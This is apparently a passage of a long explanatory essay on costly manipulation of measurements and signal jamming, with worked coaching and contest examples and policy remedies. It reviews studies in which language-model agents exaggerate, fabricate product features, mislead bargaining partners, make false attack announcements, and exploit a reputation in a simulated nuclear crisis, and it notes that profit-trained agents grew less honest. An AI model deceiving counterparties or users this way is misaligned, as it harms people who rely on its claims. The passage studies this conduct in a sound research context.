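|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 5 (k halves) | 16 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 16 | 11.8 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 16 | 13.9 | 1.1 |

Each improvement in manipulation deceives the rival for a few rounds, until the rival catches up and the manipulation is merely wasteful. If k keeps halving, each deception is also larger than the last. The next halving would raise the agent's inflation from 16 points to 32, and the rival would at first overrate the agent by more than 8 points. If k halved every round, the rival would never catch up and would end up subtracting only about a third of the inflation.

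An agent gains from such a burst only if it is ahead of its rival. Suppose A and B have each been inflating by 8 and subtracting 8 to correct for the other's inflation, and only A discovers the cheaper technique. A gets 400 in the first round instead of its usual 384, then 384 in the second and 376 in the third. By the end of the fourth round, it has lost more than it gained. Giving up the technique wouldn't help, because B now subtracts more than 8. If both discover it at once, they overrate each other equally, split the prize as before and each spend 32 instead of 16.

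These figures assume that A considers only the current round. A more patient agent would inflate a little less, since inflating now teaches its rival to subtract more in later rounds.

Employers on Freelancer.com took months to adjust. Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, an application that scored 3 points higher had a 30 to 40 per cent better chance of success. This advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10 per cent after the platform introduced its AI tool the following April. The comparison with signal jamming is loose because these employers were learning how much weight to give the scores, not how much to subtract from them.

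AI agents that deal with each other thousands of times a day could learn much faster, but only if they find out how strong the other side really was. In Arghal and colleagues' model, the user learns whether the agent could do a task only if she gives the agent the task, so an agent that expects to fail may report low confidence to avoid being tested. An opponent's resolve is even harder to learn, because a rival that gives way never finds out whether its opponent would have fought.

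## What have experiments with AI agents shown?

Nobody seems to have put AI agents into the contest over 800, where each side pays to inflate its rival's measurement. In the closest experiments, language models bargain, trade or threaten each other, and they usually mislead by what they say, which costs them nothing. These experiments can test whether agents try to manipulate and whether observers allow for it, but they provide much less evidence about how much agents waste on manipulation.

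### Exaggeration that gained nothing

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) has the experiment closest to the example of the employer who subtracts 8 points. A language model is given a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message about it to a receiver, who tries to guess the number correctly. The model is told that it does best when the guess is higher than the true number by a fixed amount, called the bias.

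Messages are free, so this is cheap talk. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such a sender can credibly report only a range. With a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two ranges, below and above 0.26. The receiver guesses the midpoint of the reported range, 0.13 or 0.63. A sender who sees 0.26 would like a guess of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both midpoints, so this sender doesn't mind which range it reports. With a bias of 0.01, there can be seven ranges.

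The models used a simpler strategy and reported the true number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Instructions that stressed honesty produced almost the same reports as instructions that stressed the model's own payoff. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had fitted the receiver, a statistical procedure, to pairs of messages and true numbers, so it subtracted the bias and recovered the true number.

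Adding exactly the bias is the sender's best message if the receiver takes it at face value. The models therefore acted as if the receiver would believe them, though it didn't. But they could hardly have done better. The sender's loss is the square of the distance between the guess it gets and the guess it wants. With a bias of 0.12, the loss from sending exact numbers was 0.0144, while reporting only which of two ranges the number fell in would have raised it to about 0.05. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the models are honest or that they can't scheme. The experiment tests only attempted manipulation, since the receiver is designed to discount correctly.

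### Misleading messages and the price of rice

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had AI agents bargain with each other as buyer and seller. One of the ten products is a kilogram of rice. The lowest price the seller can accept without a loss is between $1.20 and $2.10, and the highest price the buyer can pay without a loss is between $2.10 and $3.00. In each round, both sides submit a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer offers at least as much as the seller asks, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. If six rounds pass without a deal, neither gains anything.

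Both sides know both limits in one condition, only the buyer knows both in another, only the seller does in a third, and each side knows only its own limit in the fourth. Five models each played 80 negotiations per condition against copies of themselves.

A language model, GPT-5.2, then compared each transcript with the true limits and scored honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. When only one side knew both limits, its honesty averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one case, a seller with a limit of $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. The uninformed side's credulity averaged between 2.3 and 2.7, slightly more trusting than the midpoint. A second judge ranked the experiments almost identically for honesty, though it used a different threshold between misleading and lying.

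With all five models, the uninformed side got more of the gain from trade than the informed side. Under standard bargaining theory, the informed side should get most of the gain even without deception, and misleading a trusting opponent should also help it. The table shows the uninformed side's share of the gain, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share |
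|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

This is mostly because of the opening offers. Suppose the seller's limit is $1.80. A buyer who knows this has little reason to bid $1.30, but a buyer who knows only that the limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 might try it. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in 66 to 71 per cent of negotiations, compared with 5 to 7 per cent when both sides knew both limits. They made concessions later but still finished ahead. Informed agents facing uninformed ones opened more gently and conceded more than when both sides were informed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that ignorance worked like a commitment to a tough position, while agents who knew that a deal was possible settled for one.

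To see how much the messages mattered, the researchers had GPT-5.2 bargain with prices alone. The uninformed buyer's advantage fell from 0.178 of the gain to 0.095, while the uninformed seller's hardly changed (0.073 with messages and 0.056 without). The buyer did worse without messages, though it should have done better if the informed seller's misleading messages had been working. But the buyer also lost its own messages, so the test can't show whose messages made the difference.

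The observers seem to have trusted much of what they heard, so discounting apparently doesn't explain why manipulation failed here. The price depended more on who made a bold opening offer than on what the observers heard.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between knowing something and using it. Two copies of a Qwen3 model negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty, with 100 trials in each condition. When only the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the seller's result fell by 0.044 and the buyer's rose by 0.069, on a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal). By the middle of a negotiation, roughly 70 per cent of the priorities that informed agents attributed to the other side were correct, but the final price followed the first price that anyone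 named much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price.

If an observer's estimates hardly affect what it concedes, the stake, v, is small and an agent has little incentive to spend resources on raising those estimates. It would do better to open with a bold price, which requires none. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The most successful model opened far from its limit and then conceded in measured steps, which won it the largest share of the gain and the most deals. This could change as models improve, because agents that made better use of their estimates would give their rivals more reason to manipulate them.

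### Training agents for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns more reward. The reward was the agent's own share of the gain, or zero if the negotiation failed, with no bonus or penalty for honesty.

Against an untrained seller, a trained buyer that knew both sides' limits lowered the price by about 45 per cent of the gain, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. With the roles reversed, a trained seller raised the price by 35 or 47 per cent of the gain, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. The method that produced the 47 per cent rise pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers who agreed lost money on average.

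The trained buyer got its better price through its messages. When the researchers removed them, the price reduction shrank from 0.217 of the gain to 0.012. Free messages can evidently influence an observer that never adapts to them. The trained seller relied on aggressive offers. Without messages, it kept its higher price but, in one condition, closed 2.5 per cent of negotiations instead of 63 per cent.

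When the model trained against itself, both roles could adapt, so the buyer should have learned to discount what the seller told it. But when each side knew only its own limit, the judge's mark for the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 or 0.43, depending on the method, while its mark for the buyer's credulity rose by about 0.15. This is the opposite of what the signal-jamming model would predict, but the evidence is weak because the rise in credulity was small, the mark reflected only how trusting the buyer seemed, and a single network played both roles.

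Self-play also lowered the two sides' total gain, by up to 0.14 of the amount available. Every deal in this game produces the whole gain, whatever the price, so the total can fall only when negotiations fail. A loss of 0.14 means about 14 more failures in every 100 negotiations. Nobody spent anything on manipulation, so this loss is less like the waste in the contest over 800 than like the loss in Fearon's wars, where one side demands too much and both lose the settlement they could have had.

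Training can raise or lower the number of failed deals. Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models on examples of negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gain but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent then restored deals but reduced the models' share. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from accepting a bad price.

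### Declared intentions and actual moves

Agents can also mislead each other about what they will do next. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of GPT-5 mini manage small economies that drew on a shared natural resource and could raid their neighbours. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could restore the resource. Each turn, an agent could announce whom it would attack on the next turn, if anyone, and the researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did. They found that 44 per cent of announcements were false when agents had no permission to lie, and 65 per cent when the instructions allowed lying.

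In most of the false announcements, an agent made a threat it didn't carry out or attacked a different neighbour from the one it had named. Agents promised peace and then attacked in no more than about 2 per cent of announcements. Showing agents how truthful each neighbour had been didn't change the overall rate of false announcements.

The 44 per cent probably overstates the amount of lying. An agent that announces a raid, sees its target double its army and calls the raid off has changed its mind, but is counted as bluffing. In *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, Boyuan Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) define deception as requiring the receiver to form a false belief and act on it in a way that benefits the sender, or could. Bhandary and colleagues didn't measure what neighbours believed, so their figure is at most a count of attempts to deceive. The agents apparently took some notice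 of the announcements, since allowing them cut the share of games that ended in collapse of the shared resource from 40 to 7 per cent.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model forecast its opponent's next move, publicly declared an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the declaration. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne scored the actions on a ladder that reached 1,000 for full nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions in words, not the scores.

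At low stakes, Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its declarations 84 per cent of the time. Once a crisis turned nuclear, it went further than it had declared in 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones. In principle, opponents could have corrected for this by expecting Claude to go further than it declared when the stakes were high, but Payne reports that they were unable to adapt. GPT-5.2 attributed the gap between Claude's declarations and actions to poor calibration or poor control, not strategy. Opponents rated Claude's declarations highly credible 51 per cent of the time and not credible only 8 per cent of the time, perhaps because it had been so reliable at low stakes.

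GPT-5.2 misled an opponent in a different way. In one game against Gemini 3 Flash, it had long threatened more drastic actions than it took. On turn 18, for example, it declared an action at 350 on the ladder and took one at 80. Gemini noted this gap and forecast a conventional mobilization for the next turn. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 declared an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes, at 725, and chose that action. The simulation imitates accidents by occasionally replacing an action with a more drastic one, and one of these accidents escalated the strikes to full nuclear war.

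Gemini had sensibly discounted GPT-5.2's threats as exaggerated, but GPT-5.2's behaviour had changed. Deadlines seem to have had this effect on GPT-5.2 throughout the tournament. It won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. Payne describes the strike as GPT-5.2 turning its reputation into a weapon. But in the reasoning he quotes, GPT-5.2 presents the strike as a limited way to force the enemy to halt and doesn't mention lulling Gemini. Its earlier restraint may have been a habit that it dropped when time ran short.

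### How well AI observers discount

An observer has to respond to messages before it can discount them. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports an experiment in which four models sent numbers to each other in simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Receivers' decisions depended on the numbers that other agents had sent, but not on random numbers presented in the same way. The receivers therefore treated the sent numbers as messages, though they may have given them too much or too little weight.

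Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, ran a tournament in which models both persuaded and judged. Good persuaders tended to be poor judges, and vice versa. Even strong models fell short of the best available responses by roughly 15 to 50 per cent. These results count against the idea that an agent can work out how much a copy of itself exaggerates by asking what it would do in the copy's place, since a model may be good at exaggerating but bad at recognizing exaggeration.

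The card game in Müller and Müller's *Cattle Trade* (2026) contains something quite close to a jammed measurement. To win an animal from an opponent, a player offers money cards face down. The opponent can count the cards but not see their values, and some are worth zero, so three cards might be worth 150 coins or nothing. The number of cards is the measurement, and adding a zero card inflates it. The opponent can accept without looking or make a counteroffer, in which case the higher offer wins.

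Müller and Müller ran 242 games with seven language models and three simple programs. One program tracked the cards that players had revealed and estimated each opponent's remaining money. It ranked above six of the seven language models, although they received the same public information. The program also differed from the models in other ways, but its success suggests that they failed to use a lot of helpful evidence. Müller and Müller used cheaper models and had them reason only briefly, so stronger models might do better.

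Money is scarce in this game, so mistakes can be expensive. When Gemini 3 Flash, the most successful model, won such a contest, it typically offered about three times as much as it needed to. For example, if its opponent offered 90 and it needed 100 to win, it would offer about 290. But the two sides exchange their offers, so the extra coins go to the opponent, whereas money spent on coaching is wasted. The extra coins also raise the actual offer rather than just making it look better.

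### When false claims cost sales or money

Two simulated markets come closer to testing the cost side of the model. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI merchants write product listings and can invent attractive features. Merchants whose instructions told them to be honest but also put them under competitive pressure still had fabrication rates of 63 to 80 per cent.

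The researchers then set up the market so that false claims reduced sales. Misled customers complained, which lowered the merchant's rating, and merchants with lower ratings sold less. After each fall in its rating, the merchant also received a note telling it to reconsider anything that might have hurt its reputation or sales. These merchants fabricated much less than those whose ratings stayed high whatever they claimed. A placebo note sent at the same times didn't explain the difference.

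This agrees with the model's prediction that people manipulate less when it costs more. But the applicant in the coaching example compares cost and benefit without a reminder, whereas just stating the reputation rule in the merchants' instructions didn't produce the same self-correcting reasoning. An agent that doesn't connect its losses with its own conduct might manipulate more than the model predicts.

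In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers. Sellers knew the quality of their goods, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's ratings until they had paid. When ratings were the only check, sellers misrepresented quality. They deceived buyers less when they could back a claim with a deposit that they would lose if a buyer proved the claim false.

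In both markets, the cost falls on sellers whose false claims draw complaints or challenges, so an honest seller can largely avoid it. By contrast, an applicant who stopped buying coaching would end up worse off. None of these experiments makes an agent pay for each extra point it adds to a measurement. They provide some evidence about attempted manipulation and a little about how observers discount it, but they don't show whether agents would keep paying for manipulation that observers see through.

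### An experiment with costly manipulation

A suitable experiment could reuse the numbers from the coaching example. In each round, a computer draws a candidate's strength and luck at random. An AI agent playing the candidate doesn't know its strength, but it can secretly add e points to the measurement, which reduces its payoff by e²/4. A second agent, the assessor, sees the measurement and estimates the strength. The candidate earns 8 for each point of the estimate, and the assessor loses the square of its error.

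The researchers would then halve the cost of manipulation and see what changed. A comparison group in which the assessor can see the candidate's strength would show how much agents spend by mistake, as it did in Koch and colleagues' experiment.

| | Cost e²/4 | Cost e²/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Points added, strength hidden | 8 | 16 |
| Candidate's spending, strength hidden | 16 | 32 |
| Average error if the assessor discounts correctly | 0 | 0 |
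| Average error if the assessor subtracts nothing | 4 too high | 8 too high |
| Points added, strength visible | 0 | 0 |

If the candidate spends as predicted and the average error stays near zero, the manipulation isn't deceiving the assessor, as the model predicts. If spending is high and the estimates are too high on average, the manipulation is deceiving the assessor. With a typical error of 7.1 points, 400 rounds would measure the average error to within about 0.7 of a point, which is enough to tell the two cases apart. The assessor should raise its estimate by only half a point for each extra point in the measurement. An assessor that raised it by a full point would be ignoring luck, which is a different mistake from ignoring manipulation.

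Researchers could replace one side at a time with a simple program. An AI candidate could face one program that always subtracts 8 points and another that never subtracts any, knowing which one it faces. It should add 8 points in both cases. If it adds less against the first program, it is making the mistake Stein described, of not bothering because nobody will be fooled. An AI assessor could face a program that adds 8 points for 50 rounds and 16 in each round after that. If the assessor learns the true strength after each round, researchers could measure how quickly it adjusts.

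The prompt would need careful wording because a model trained to be honest might refuse to "inflate" a measurement but agree to "add points" to it. Low spending could therefore result from honesty training as well as from poor reasoning. Running the experiment with both wordings would distinguish these explanations.

The next step would be to run the contest over 800, with two candidates and an assessor for each side. The assessors should be separate agents that earn money only for accuracy, so that they have no reason to understate the rival's strength. In a stricter version, candidates would give up something they need instead of points, such as part of the computing allowance for a second, useful task, so that the waste would be the work they failed to do.

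## What would reduce the waste?

The applicant buys vλ/k points of coaching and pays (vλ)²/(2k) for them. A remedy can make a higher estimate less valuable to her (lower v), give the score less weight in that estimate (lower λ), or make coaching more expensive (raise k). Halving v or λ cuts the waste from 16 to 4, while doubling k only cuts it to 8. All of these have drawbacks, often for someone other than the applicant.

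### Showing the coaching to the employer

An employer who could see how much coaching each applicant had bought would subtract its effect, so applicants would stop buying it. In Koch and colleagues' experiment, managers made less effort when firms could see their ability, though they didn't stop completely.

Random checks would greatly reduce the waste. Suppose the employer picks half of the applicants at random and learns exactly how much coaching each one had. An extra point then helps an applicant only if she isn't checked, so she buys 4 points instead of 8 and pays 4 instead of 16.

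A vague record of everybody's coaching is less useful. Suppose a teacher who knows nothing about an applicant's ability gives the employer a rough guess of how much coaching she had. In the model, the employer is already certain that a sensible applicant buys 8 points. If the teacher guesses 12, the employer concludes that the teacher is wrong and still subtracts 8. Dewatripont and colleagues prove more generally that extra evidence doesn't change the incentive if it wouldn't change the market's estimate of talent. Real employers are less certain, and when applicants' stakes differ, even a rough guess gives employers some information about who bought more.

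One objection is that applicants would control what the employer sees. An applicant could show the receipts for only some of her lessons, or practise at home, where nobody keeps a record. Visible effort can also become attractive as a way to show willingness, as it did for the managers in Erfurt.

Unlike a record of coaching, a more precise test increases the waste, because it measures the sum of ability and coaching more exactly without separating the two. With no noise, applicants would buy 16 points and pay 64. The employer would at least learn everyone's ability, whereas the investor in Ekmekci and colleagues' model could end up worse off with more precise reports. Evidence that coaching can't affect, such as the interview described earlier, reduces both the waste and the employer's error. Where such evidence is cheap to get, it is probably the best remedy.

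### Promising to rely on the score less

The employer could announce that she will add only 0.4 of any surprise to her estimate, instead of 0.5. Applicants would then buy 8 × 0.4/0.5 = 6.4 points and pay about 10. Her estimates would become slightly less accurate. With a weight of w, she misses a share 1 − w of the difference between an applicant's ability and the average, and mistakes a share w of the applicant's luck for ability. Her mean squared error, the average of the square of her errors, is therefore

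100(1 − w)² + 100w².

| Weight on the score | Coaching bought | Cost to the applicant | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 16 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 10.2 | 52 |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 58 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 68 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The first small cut in the weight adds little error, because error is lowest at a weight of 0.5 and changes little near that point. If one unit of squared error is as bad for the employer as one unit of coaching is for the applicant, the best weight is about 0.38.

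Once the scores are in, however, the employer is tempted to break her promise. The applicants have already paid for their coaching, so keeping the promise can no longer save them money. She knows that they bought 6.4 points, and once she subtracts these, the scores are as informative as they would be without coaching. Going back to a weight of 0.5 would reduce her mean squared error from 52 to 50. Applicants who expect her to do this will buy 8 points from the start.

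In this example, the employer has no reason to make the promise, because the applicants get the savings and her estimates become less accurate. The promise would have to come from someone who cares about both effects, such as a regulator. Able applicants might object, because the estimate for an applicant with an ability of 120 would average 108 instead of 110.

Frankel and Kartik show in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that the observer can benefit from making such a promise. People in their model manipulate by different amounts, as in the example with unknown stakes, which adds noise to the data. A lower weight reduces that noise. In one example, an observer who reacts to the data ends up with a weight of 0.68, and committing to 0.59 instead reduces the mean squared error by about 9 per cent. But the commitment also makes the data more reliable, so once the data arrive, the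 observer is tempted to break it and use a weight of 0.74.

If everyone manipulated by the same amount, as in the coaching example, a lower weight wouldn't make the data more informative, so an observer who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to promise one. When people's stakes differ, a lower weight can reduce both waste and error. For example, the AI agents with hidden instructions wasted 35 each when manipulation was very easy (k = 0.05) and their rivals gave the measurement a weight of 0.21. If the rivals could commit to 0.17, the waste would fall to 24 and the typical error from 8.9 to 8.8. But after seeing the measurement, the rivals would want to use 0.26.

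Frankel and Kartik think that a large search engine could benefit from such a commitment, because websites adapt specifically to its rule. A single college has less to gain. If it gave test scores too little weight, it would choose students less well than its competitors, and applicants would keep preparing for the other colleges. Colleges would have to act together, or a government would have to step in.

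### Keeping the details from the observer

An observer who never sees the detailed data can't break a promise about how to use it. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, studies an intermediary, such as a credit-scoring company, that combines several facts about a borrower into one score. The lender sees only the score and can respond to it however it likes.

The company can't just reduce every weight, because the lender would notice that the scores were too close together and stretch them out again. It has to give some facts less weight than the lender would and others more, so that the lender does best to take the score at face value. It tends to underweight facts that some borrowers can manipulate much more easily than others. The lender knows this but can't undo it, because a single number doesn't show the individual facts behind it.

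Ball's reason for underweighting is the same as Frankel and Kartik's. If all borrowers found manipulation equally easy, the lender could subtract its effect, and the company should show the lender everything. Even when borrowers differ, the gain from using a score can be very small. In an example with two facts, borrowers' ability to manipulate varies twice as much for one as for the other. Ball's formulas imply that the company's score reduces the lender's mean squared error by less than 1 per cent compared with showing both facts.

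A test board could also report only whether each applicant passed. If the pass mark in the coaching example is the average score, the employer estimates an ability of 105.6 for applicants who pass and 94.4 for those who fail. One more point of coaching makes a pass 2.8 percentage points more likely, so it raises the employer's estimate by 0.32 points on average, instead of 0.5. Applicants buy 5.1 points of coaching and pay 6.5. This method doesn't require anyone to keep a promise, but it raises the employer's mean squared error from 50 to 68. If the employer saw exact scores and kept a commitment to give them a weight of 0.32, the waste would be the same and the error would be only 57.

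Dewatripont and colleagues derive a formula that explains this loss. If ability follows a bell curve and effort simply adds to it, one more point raises the average estimate by a fraction of a point equal to the share of the variance in ability that the estimates capture. That share is 50 per cent with exact scores and 32 per cent with pass or fail. Any blurring of the scores therefore weakens the incentive only in proportion to the information it destroys. If ability doesn't follow a bell curve, blurring can even strengthen the incentive, as it did for the students whose ability was 0, 1 or 5.

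Other economists have looked for ratings that encourage as much effort as possible, which makes sense when the effort is useful. Ball cites Rodina's work on this problem and Hörner and Lambert's *Motivational Ratings* (2021), which finds the best such rating for a career like the one in Holmström's model. Reducing wasted effort is the opposite aim, so a rating that is good for one purpose may be bad for the other.

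### Putting less at stake

In the contest over 800, each point of estimated strength moved 1 per cent of the prize. If A and B agreed beforehand to halve that share, the stake would fall from 8 to 4, and each side would inflate by 4 points and waste 4 instead of 16.

Both sides gain 12 from this rule if neither knows which is stronger. But a side that knows it is 20 points stronger expects 60 per cent of the prize under the old rule and 55 per cent under the new one, so it would lose 40 to save 12. Any side sure it is more than 6 points stronger would refuse the new rule. If somebody imposed it anyway, a strong side might prefer to fight.

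Splitting a large decision into several smaller ones can also help. Suppose four tests of different skills each decide a quarter of what one test used to decide. An applicant would buy 2 points of coaching for each test and pay 4 in total instead of 16. This works only if each test needs its own coaching. If the same lessons raised all four scores, each point of coaching would count on every test, and she would buy 8 points as before.

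### Making manipulation more expensive

Suppose the test board changes its questions so often that coaching costs twice as much for any given number of points. Applicants then buy 4 points instead of 8 and pay 8 instead of 16. However expensive coaching is, they stop when the next point would cost 4, which is what a point is worth to them. The first point costs almost nothing and the last costs 4, so the average cost per point is 2 in either case. The waste falls because applicants buy fewer points, so this remedy may fail if they have already reached a limit on how many they can add.

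A fine would waste less, because somebody receives the money. If fines accounted for the whole increase in cost, applicants would spend 4 on coaching and 4 on fines. But anyone who could detect coaching well enough to fine applicants for it could also tell the employer, who would then subtract its effect exactly.

Coaching may also teach something useful. In the earlier example where each point was also worth 4 to somebody, the 8 points brought a net gain of 16, and doubling k would halve that gain to 8. Since a point costs 2 on average, making coaching more expensive helps only if its other benefits are worth less than 2 a point. Frankel and Kartik reach a similar conclusion about the weight on the data. An observer who cares about the cost of manipulation should reduce the weight even further, while one who wants more effort from people may do better to raise it.

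### Agreeing on inspections

A and B would each be 16 better off if neither inflated, but an agreement to stop needs a way to catch cheats. A side that secretly inflated by 8 while its rival subtracted nothing would gain 16 in that round. Suppose the agreement ends for good if inspectors catch anyone cheating, and each side values the next round at 0.9 of the present one. A cheat who is caught then loses future savings worth 144 today, so inspectors need to catch cheating only one time in nine to deter it.

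Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why rival states still often refuse inspections. A state must show inspectors enough to prove that it is keeping the agreement, but not so much that its rival can use the information against it. In the contest, the agreement is worth 160 to each side, counting the present round. If an inspection revealed a weakness that let A take 200 from B, A would do better to break the agreement, so B would keep the inspectors out. Their model implies that the two sides can always reach a deal when inspections carry no such risk, even if monitoring is imperfect.

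The danger of inspections depends largely on what else inspectors would see. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which take years to build and are hard to hide from ordinary spies. They made no similar deal on armies or aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material were, and that France would then doubt Britain's promise to protect it against Germany. This fear makes sense only if France overrated those stocks, so France can't have been discounting fully.

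Iraq blocked inspections in the 1990s, but investigators later found that it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman read it mainly as a sign that the regime feared for its safety.

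The United States and the Soviet Union got around the problem when they agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles in 1987. The Americans had first asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. They later devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

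These cases show that leaders worried about what inspectors would learn, but it is harder to show that this worry decided the outcome. The danger of inspections was partly a matter of opinion. Soviet leaders accepted them after deciding that their generals' secrecy mostly protected bureaucratic incompetence, so a change in domestic politics may explain the deal almost as well as the sensor does. Vaynman's later book on such changes, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

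### Checking what AI agents claim

AI agents already have public records, but some are easy to falsify. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a live system that records ratings of AI agents on a blockchain. The system hardly limits how large a rating can be, so if a client takes a simple average, a single rating can move an agent's score to almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Even with a sensible limit on each rating, five or fewer top ratings would lift most agents above a high threshold, so k in the model is close to zero.

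*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a way to make agents' claims more reliable. When a platform picks the agents that report the highest chance of succeeding at a task, an agent just below the cut-off gains by exaggerating. A common remedy is the Brier score, which penalizes an agent by the square of the difference between its stated probability and the result (1 for success and 0 for failure). But if the agent's true chance is 58 per cent and the cut-off is 60, exaggerating by 2 points raises its expected penalty by only 0.02², or 0.0004, and the benefit of being picked may be much larger. As with the first point of coaching, a small exaggeration has almost no downside for the agent.

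The proposal combines a score of this kind with audits and a payment that offsets what the agent gains from being picked. The paper tests it on constructed cases in which a false report could get an agent past the cut-off. Lying was the agent's best choice in all the cases when the platform simply picked the highest answers, in 28 per cent with the Brier score, and in none with the full proposal. These figures describe what a self-interested agent should do, not what language models did. The platform also has to offset the gain correctly, which may be difficult if being picked helps the agent win work elsewhere.

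Intentions are harder to check than success rates. Two agents could show each other their owners' instructions, which would reveal the stakes and make discounting easier. But the instructions might also include the lowest price an owner would accept, so the agents would face the same problem as Coe and Vaynman's states. The untrained agents that bargained over rice used such information poorly, but a buyer trained for profit used it to push the price down sharply.

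A neutral program, similar to the missile sensor, might work better. It could read both owners' instructions to their agents and report only whether either owner had told its agent to inflate the measurement. It would miss agents that inflate the measurement without being told to, as the AI merchants did when they invented product features despite instructions to be honest.
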